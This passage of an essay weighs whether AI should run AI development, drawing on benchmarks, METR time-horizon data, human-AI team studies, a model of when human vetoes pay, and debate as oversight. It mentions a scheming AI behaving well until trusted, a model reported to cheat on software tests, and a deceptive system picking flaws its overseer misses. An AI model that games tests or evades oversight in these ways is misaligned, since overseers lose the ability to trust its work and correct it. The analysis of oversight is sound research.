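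Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a human can add almost nothing to a chess engine. But they think few real tasks are like chess, because human performance is often already close to the limit of what is possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear failure of either prediction would weaken their position. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned readers who had warmed to their thesis after the disappointing release of GPT-5 that a single release is poor evidence about the path of AI. By the same standard, one impressive release is also poor evidence, though a run of them would be harder to dismiss.

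Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misaligned systems would be caught early, because organisations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. This is convincing about stupid systems, but a scheming one would behave well until it had the job. They call deception an engineering problem and note that defenders can examine a system's internals. They also class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. Further measurement removed the worry, but preparing for an impact would have been reasonable if that measurement hadn't come in time.

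The argument that AI will bring change slowly is weakest for AI development itself. It assumes that customers will hesitate, regulators will intervene and firms will have to reorganise, and it places most of the risk in deployment. Few of these obstacles would slow an AI company that uses its own systems to build the next ones. Such a company needs no outside customer, already has the expertise, and can adopt a new system the day training finishes.

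Narayanan took up this case in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He said the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. But he argued that an AI that builds its successor could be anything from an automated search through minor settings to a replacement for all the world's AI researchers. In his view, the first wouldn't lead to the second, because AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at those that need creativity or judgement. He said neither would automatically lead to superintelligence, since medical trials, for instance, would still take years.

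He also gave a reason for human control that doesn't depend on forecasts. Safety researchers sometimes imagine AIs that own companies and hire and fire people, and ask how to align them. Narayanan thinks such a future would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AIs behaved well. He expects preventing it to take policy and politics. The essay claimed that people can stay in control without drastic intervention, but it now looks more like they will have to fight for that control.

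Critics dispute this position on several grounds. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to think people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, and adds that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. A post titled *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. If they did, humans would be only nominally in charge, and it would be hard to call the technology normal.

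The journalist Derek Thompson admires the essay but asks what happens if it is wrong. He thinks the risks of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply to him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that governments could restrict nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI needs no comparably scarce material, and rivals can match the leading systems within months. In their view, restrictions would therefore have to become steadily harsher, and safety would depend on a single barrier. They would rather build resilience, such as through better defences for hospitals and power grids and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

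This is a strong reply about criminals and terrorists. It also counts against the prohibition on superintelligence, which would need the same harsh enforcement. But secure hospitals wouldn't stop a company from letting its own AI decide what to build next.

### What AI could still do

A prohibition on superintelligence would leave most present uses of AI alone. Yampolskiy recommends systems that far exceed people in one field, such as protein structure, and Keep The Future Human, a campaign against building AI that replaces humans, wants "Tool AI" that people can control. Such tools could write code and run experiments for ordinary AI products, but they could also do so for a superintelligence, and the Statement doesn't specify how close to one developers may come. A proposal in Axios' *First look* (2026) would let developers approach superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of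 a single year.

Russell's design would let machines do any of the work, including checking the research and choosing its direction, provided that people could always switch them off. Bengio and colleagues would let Scientist AI propose experiments and review what other systems do, while people set the acceptable level of risk. But they would also use it to help build a superintelligence, so their plan could end in a staged handover like Clymer's unless people kept making the final decisions afterwards.

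Narayanan distinguishes building from steering. He expects AI to take over more and more of the building while people set the direction. In AI research, people would do the evaluation, and he suggests that perhaps half of the papers at a major conference should be about it. He calls automated peer review a trap, because whoever judges which research is good controls where the field goes next. This limit is stricter than it sounds, because automating review would be one of the easiest ways for companies to save money as AI systems produce more research than people can read.

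In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, propose that developers train AI specifically to collaborate on AI research, so that people become more capable along with it. AI would take part in every stage, from the first idea to the experiment, always alongside human researchers. The proposal gives companies a goal other than autonomy, but it doesn't explain why a company would keep the human partner if the AI eventually worked better alone.

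Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), would keep humans in charge even if AI outperformed them. They distinguish AI that pursues objectives people have set, AI that also adapts to changes around it, and AI that develops its own objectives. They would never allow the third kind without responsible human oversight, and they reject any date after which people could drop this rule. Some of their reasons, such as the human prejudices that AI absorbs from its training data, don't disappear as AI becomes more capable. But if an AI ever became more trustworthy than its overseers, a permanent rule would require people to keep overruling it without being able to say what evidence would change their minds.

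## Will AI outperform people at every intellectual task?

The case for a handover depends on AI becoming better than people, and "better than people" can mean at least four things:

- AI is better on average, across all intellectual tasks.
- AI is better at most intellectual tasks.
- AI is better at every intellectual task.
- AI is better at every intellectual task and does it at lower cost.

An AI can be better than people on average without being better at most tasks, and vice versa. Suppose people score 50 on each of three tasks. An AI that scores 100, 40 and 40 has a higher average but loses on two tasks. An AI that scores 60, 60 and 0 wins on two tasks but has a lower average.

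The argument for putting AI in charge requires AI to outperform people at every task involved in AI development, but not at unrelated tasks such as writing novels. A high average across the relevant tasks isn't enough, because an AI that writes superb code could still fail to notice that a safety test was broken. Clymer's capability condition applies the same standard to a single job by requiring that an AI be better at everything a delegated task involves. When the job is the whole of AI development, this standard is hardly any easier to meet than outperforming people at every intellectual task, because deciding what to build and when to release it draws on forecasting, politics and ethics as well as engineering.

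The answer also depends on which people the AI is compared with. The people who run AI development now are experts who work in teams and use AI, so an AI working alone should be compared with a good team that uses the same AI. An AI could outperform every unaided researcher and still do worse than that team.

The claim that AI will outperform people at every intellectual task is best read as meaning that AI will be at least as good as people at every task and better wherever improvement is possible. The literal claim is false because some tasks leave no room for improvement. For example, two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could do no better against either of them.

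Cost matters to the forecast that competition will put AI in charge whatever anyone thinks, but not to whether AI should be in charge, since an expensive AI could still be the best judge of whether to release a model.

### The case in principle

The usual argument that AI will surpass people at every intellectual task begins with the brain, a physical system that can already do all the intellectual tasks people can. If one physical system can do them, another could too. Nothing known about physics or computation limits such a system to the human level. Evolution had only slow nerve cells and about 20 watts of power to work with, while engineers can use faster parts and more of them, and can copy a system once it is trained.

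This is a good argument that such machines are possible, but it doesn't show when they might be built or that present methods lead there. Similarly, the sun proves that fusion can release energy, but nobody yet sells electricity from a fusion plant.

The physicist Roger Penrose, the best-known dissenter, used Gödel's incompleteness theorem in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) to argue that mathematicians can recognise truths that no computer program could prove, so the brain must do something that computers can't. Most logicians reject the argument because it assumes that mathematicians reason consistently and can know that they do. Even if Penrose were right, engineers might one day build a machine that used the same physical process as the brain.

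### Which objections concern ability

A more practical objection is that developers don't know how to train AI on tasks without a checkable answer. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming because a program can mark each attempt right or wrong. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that much human work isn't like this. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

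This objection does concern ability, but it describes an obstacle rather than a limit. People acquire judgement from slow and ambiguous feedback, without an answer key, so a machine presumably could too. The lack of an answer key also makes progress hard to measure, so an AI might become better than people at choosing research directions some time before anyone could demonstrate it.

Other tasks need to be done by people, however capable AI becomes. A couple who ask an old friend to speak at their wedding want to hear from that friend, even if a machine might write a better speech. A referendum records what citizens choose, so even a perfect prediction of the result could not replace the vote. Some decisions in AI development, such as how much danger a population should accept, may also depend more on what people choose than on technical skill.

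Tasks that merely depend on human preferences are different. Harriet's advantage over Russell's robot was one of knowledge, and knowledge can be overtaken.

Economists also point to comparative advantage, which is often mistaken for a claim about ability. Suppose an hour of AI time produces 20 experiment designs or 10 safety reviews, and an hour of a person's time produces one design or two reviews of the same quality. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two designs for every review it does, while the person gives up only half a design. If the person spends ten hours reviewing instead of producing ten designs, the 20 reviews free two hours of AI time, which is enough for 40 designs.

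So people can remain useful when AI is better at everything, but they may not be useful enough to earn a living. Suppose an hour of AI time costs a dollar, and ten hours of human reviewing saves two hours of AI time. The company saves two dollars, so it would pay the reviewer at most 20 cents an hour. The benefit disappears if the company can run unlimited copies of the AI for almost nothing, or if the AI has to check the person's reviews. Even when comparative advantage gives people work, it doesn't give them authority, because an assistant can be useful without making the final decisions.

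### Puzzles and mathematics

It is hard to argue in late 2026 that AI can't do some well-defined task. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must find out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

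The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so the model can still use them. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how much these features helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the standard harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

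Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. With the more generous harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

The standard harness is better for comparing models, because it treats every company's model alike. The other may be better for comparing AI with people, because people remember what they were thinking between moves. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline was the median number of actions among players who finished the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way, and admits that it was wrong.

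But these players were not experts, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

The mathematics test FrontierMath does set an expert standard. Epoch AI, a research institute, wrote its hardest problems, called Tier 4, to challenge professional mathematicians. The best AI solved about 5% of them when Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on a corrected version of the tier, which has 43 problems. Epoch's own figure is 97.6%, which means the model missed one problem.

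The result is hard to dispute because each problem has a definite answer. Mathematicians also have to decide which problems are worth solving, and Tier 4 doesn't test that.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can finish. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve of roughly this form:

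$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is called the 50% time horizon. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes, not how long the AI works.

According to Lee, the horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about a seventeenfold increase a year. Its estimate with the previous set of tasks was 109 days, or about tenfold a year. Both rates are very fast, but a modest change in the tasks made a large difference to the estimated annual growth.

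The method also needs tasks that the AI fails. If the AI completes nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate falls to one half lies beyond the data, and METR has to extrapolate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. By the summer, cheating was a further problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol exploited bugs and extracted hidden solutions so often that its horizon was anywhere from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The test also had few long tasks, with only five of the 228 taking people 16 hours or more.

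METR added much longer tasks in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. One press summary, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

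A horizon of a week doesn't mean that an AI can replace an employee for a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time. METR also found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That figure is out of date because the models are now old, but the criticism of which tasks get measured still applies.

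### Research without an answer key

Ideally, a test of AI research would use an important question with no published answer and a judge who knows the subject. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this in July with the questions from two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with web access, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for chips. Each original paper's authors then graded the agent's version as they would any conference submission.

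They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and began with research plans much like those of the human authors. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half the money for the model and stopped with hours left, although their papers didn't meet their own standard of success.

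The agents were instructed to have other AI systems review their drafts. The reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human authors later made, and none recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. AI systems could therefore detect many of the research's flaws but not fix them, so poor evaluation doesn't fully explain the failure.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have disliked a different approach. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan had already argued that AI is a normal technology, and the result supported their view. However, Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and, for one paper, the full record of the agent's work, so other experts can check them. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed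 in nearly all the same ways.

Most people couldn't write a NeurIPS paper in six days either, so AI's failure to do so doesn't show that it is worse than most people. But the argument for a handover requires AI to outperform the researchers who do this work now.

Stronger models have come out since. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second as of mid-November. Even so, METR's November tests found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results and those of Kirgis and colleagues are what one would expect if progress depends on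 checkable answers. They don't establish that the gap will last, and ARC Prize's mistaken prediction about efficiency is a reason not to assume it will.

### The dispute over OpenAI's own tasks

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks that its researchers actually give to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), from September, admits that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The company's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed alone:

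| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

The success rate varied a lot by type of task. Agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam finds much weaker performance in the same company's data. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long, after adjusting the figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. For Google, the figure is nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI (almost nine hours) and 41 times longer for Google. Naam acknowledges that METR's human times can be up to ten times longer than an expert would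 need, but that explains only part of the difference.

Sixteen minutes and "nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks" sound like descriptions of different systems, but a single curve can fit both. If $h$ is 130 minutes and $\beta$ is ⅔, METR's formula gives 45% success on three-hour tasks and 34% on six-hour tasks, close to OpenAI's figures. Solving it for 80% success gives

$$t = h \times 4^{-1/\beta} = \frac{130}{8} \approx 16 \text{ minutes}.$$

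The fit is only rough because Naam's figure includes his adjustment, but much of the apparent conflict comes from whether one uses 50% or 80%.

They also disagree about the speed of improvement. If $\beta$ stayed the same, the rise from 23% to 46% would mean that OpenAI's 50% horizon grew almost fivefold in seven months, at least as fast as METR's trend. Naam finds that between June and October the 80% horizon grew far more slowly than forecasters predicted. Both could be right if agents have improved more at sometimes finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones. OpenAI also warns that its researchers changed which tasks they delegated, which could account for part of the rise. Reliability is the more relevant measure for deciding whether to leave an AI in charge.

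OpenAI's researchers still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), those who trained GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. AI seems to have become a better assistant than a person before becoming a better researcher. When OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its latest internal model or with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, 27 chose the latest model.

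It can also speed up research before then. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Naam also mentions the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

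The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But the measured acceleration is on tasks whose results can be checked, and the extrapolation holds only if AI's judgement also improves or turns out not to be needed.

### Better, but at what price?

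An AI that can match people at a task may still cost more than they do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR tried to find the point where AI starts to cost more, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026.

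The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement, with AI the better buy below it and people the better buy above it. METR's estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best model, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no verified improvement. These models are no longer the newest, and the estimate for people is very uncertain, partly because most of the contestants' time went into ideas that failed. Even so, a company could reasonably use AI for most of its routine work while people still did the difficult work more cheaply.

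### How the definition moves the forecast

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants who had published at leading conferences and journals. Two of the survey's questions should have similar answers. One asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both are versions of the strongest of the four claims, since both include cost.

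The forecasts, which researchers gave in 2023, appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if AI can do every task better and more cheaply, it can do the work of every occupation. The date in the lower row should therefore be no later than the one above it, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. Social reluctance to employ machines can't justify the gap, because both definitions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Perhaps the word "occupation" made the researchers think of nurses and judges, and of the parts of a job that nobody writes down as tasks. Neither date deserves much confidence, because the experts' answer shifts by 69 years with the wording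 of the question.

In the one year between surveys, the predicted date for every task moved 13 years closer and the date for all occupations 48 years closer. The 2023 survey is now old, and its respondents had seen none of the results described above.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how a panel of experts and successful forecasters answered a narrower question from the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This excludes physical jobs such as plumbing, and requires AI to beat very good professionals rather than the best. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047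 for the forecasters with the best records. Because the 2050 date assumes arrival before 2100, the experts' forecasts imply only a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%.

Even an AI that outperformed 90th-percentile professionals in every field would not be good enough for the argument that AI should run AI development, because the people who lead research at the top AI companies are probably well above that level at their own jobs. But the argument doesn't require AI to outperform lawyers or architects, so its condition could be met much sooner. OpenAI aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This is a company's target rather than an independent forecast, and OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision.

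## Does checking by less capable humans still help?

Chess provides the best evidence that oversight becomes pointless once machines are better, though this didn't happen immediately. By 2005, programs could already beat leading grandmasters, but people could still improve the results. That year, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited their skill in directing the machines. As the programs kept improving, their human partners had less and less to add.

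If AI development follows the same course as chess, people will be able to improve the work of more capable systems only for a while. Whether oversight would then be pointless depends on how typical chess is and on whether a check has to raise average performance to be useful.

### Teams that do worse than the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. The results are in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

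People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and an AI with 73%. People who saw the AI's answers scored 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Most of these experiments therefore tested something close to human oversight of every case, and this oversight reduced performance when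 the human was the weaker judge.

Experts can have the same trouble. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other half, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4's score comes from only three runs, and doctors had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case. Goh and colleagues warn against treating it as support for letting AI diagnose patients without a doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impressions.

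*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used systems that sort cases into categories and predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

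The new analysis is itself an example of people overseeing AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had an agent from a different family of models check more. They admit that their own samples were small and that different models may make similar errors.

The experiments may also underestimate what people could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions that told participants the right answer after each case. A typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases with no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI tended to be wrong. When participants received both feedback and explanations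 of the AI's answers, humans and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). The true effect behind the positive estimate could be zero, and no study had varied feedback to measure its effect.

If people need feedback to improve, they should become better at overseeing ordinary programming, where a test soon reveals a mistake, than at overseeing safety decisions, where years may pass before anyone knows who was right. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or unreliable feedback makes it harder to learn.

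Recent medical studies allow a more favourable view. Most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research up to October 2025, reported benefits from teamwork, though usually on short-term measures rather than patients' health. But a team can outperform a doctor alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI help didn't perform significantly differently from the AI alone, but the estimate was so imprecise that they could have been much better or much worse.

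So on tasks where AI is clearly better, a person who reconsiders every answer will probably lower average performance. But an average usually gives a disastrous error the same weight as a trivial one.

### When a veto pays

Five numbers decide whether preventing a rare disaster justifies a veto that is usually mistaken. Suppose an AI makes proposals and a person can block any of them. Let

- $q$ be the share of proposals that are bad,
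- $c$ the share of bad proposals that the person catches,
- $f$ the share of good proposals that the person wrongly blocks,
- $L$ the loss from a bad decision, and
- $K$ the cost of blocking a good one.

The veto saves $qcL$ per proposal on average and costs $(1-q)fK$, so it pays when

$$qcL > (1-q)fK.$$

Now suppose an AI is far better than its overseer, and only one in 1,000 of its proposals is bad ($q = 0.001$). The overseer catches 30% of the bad proposals ($c = 0.3$) and blocks 5% of the good ones ($f = 0.05$). Out of a million proposals, the overseer stops 300 bad ones and 49,950 good ones, or about 167 good proposals for each bad one. The veto is therefore worthwhile only if $L$ is more than about 167 times $K$. If it is, the veto is worthwhile even though the overseer is wrong in over 99% of its disagreements with the AI.

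In chess, this amateur's veto would do more harm than good. Over a game of 40 moves, the amateur would block about two good moves, but would catch a bad one only once in about 83 games. That is about 167 good moves blocked for each bad one caught. Losing a game means losing one point, so the veto would help only if replacing a good move with the amateur's own choice lost less than 1/167 of a point, and it will usually lose much more.

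The result can be very different when a deployment is irreversible. Suppose that wrongly blocking the release of a safe model costs a company and its customers $100 million in delay. The veto is then worth having if a dangerous release would do more than about $16.7 billion of damage, which is equivalent to about 1,700 deaths if we value a life at $10 million. Someone who thinks a released model could help start a pandemic will expect far greater losses, so even this rather poor reviewer would be worth having. But $K$ can also be large, because delaying a model that would have helped cure a disease leads to deaths, and a delay might let a less careful rival get ahead.

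This reviewer's judgement is useful only if $L$ is between about 167 and about 1,356 times $K$. If $L$ is lower, the company should approve everything. If $L$ is higher, even the proposals that the reviewer approves are too dangerous on average, because out of the million proposals, 700 bad ones and 949,050 good ones get past the veto, or about one bad proposal for every 1,356 good ones. In that case the company should carry out none of them until it has a better AI or a better check.

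The claim that oversight becomes pointless is partly right, because a veto is harder to justify as the AI improves. If only one proposal in 10,000 is bad, $L$ must exceed about 1,667 times $K$ before the same veto is worthwhile. But $L$ may grow too, because people give a system more important decisions as they come to trust it. The AI might move from drafting code, where it can break a program, to being in charge of AI development, where it could release a dangerous successor.

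Nobody knows these numbers very well, especially $q$. The calculation also assumes that the bad proposals are ordinary mistakes. A deceptive system would choose the bad proposals that its overseer was least likely to catch, which would reduce $c$.

Checking also takes reviewers' time, which the inequality leaves out. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind borrow the idea of "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. They argue that people need to find the equivalent number for AI agents. They also recommend stricter control over irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, than over tasks like drafting an email. A company could follow this advice by letting agents run thousands of reversible experiments unchecked and saving its reviewers for the few decisions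 with a large $L$.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

A reviewer who is much less able than the system under review can still have a high $c$ if checking the work is easier than producing it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a person who could never have proved a theorem can run a program that checks every line of the proof. In such cases, the reviewer doesn't need to trust whoever produced the work or understand how they did it.

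This advantage disappears when the reviewer doesn't know what a correct answer looks like. Tomašev and colleagues argue that open-ended research, unlike a mathematical proof, needs either a worker people can trust or expensive supervision. A reviewer can confirm that the arithmetic in a safety report is correct without noticing that its tests were for the wrong danger.

Checking can even be harder than doing. To show that a large program has no hidden flaw, a reviewer has to rule out every place where one could be, while someone hiding a flaw needs only one place to put it. A decision to release a model rests partly on a similar claim, that the model won't do anything disastrous in any situation it will meet, and reviewers can test only some of those situations.

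Several weak reviewers can do much better than one, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose ten people each catch 30% of bad proposals and block 5% of good ones, and the company stops a proposal when at least three of them object. If their judgements are independent, the group catches about 62% of the bad proposals and blocks about 1.2% of the good ones. The veto is then worthwhile once $L$ exceeds about 19 times $K$, instead of 167. But if all ten have the same training and always object to the same proposals, they are no better than one reviewer and cost ten times as much.

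For this reason, people can also add something to an AI's judgement even when their own is worse. Berger and colleagues say that combining independent human and AI judgements by a statistical rule reliably beats either alone. The losses in the experiments arise when people see the AI's answer and then decide what to do with it. But independence is hard to preserve. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI systems often rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions, so their agreement may confirm very little. A human reviewer who has read only the AI's summary of an experiment is hardly independent of the AI.

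### Debate

People may be able to use AI systems to help check those same systems. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad argument, because the other debater has an incentive to point it out.

Suppose one debater defends a conclusion with an argument of 1,024 steps. The other says the mistake is in the first half, then narrows it to the second quarter, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge needs to understand only that step. Mathematical results support the idea in theory. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount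 of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time.

Real debaters don't argue perfectly, and real arguments don't always divide into steps that anyone can check. A debater might present a long argument that the opponent knows is wrong but can't identify the step where it fails. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether debate helps actual judges.

The latest experiments with people are moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for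 one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

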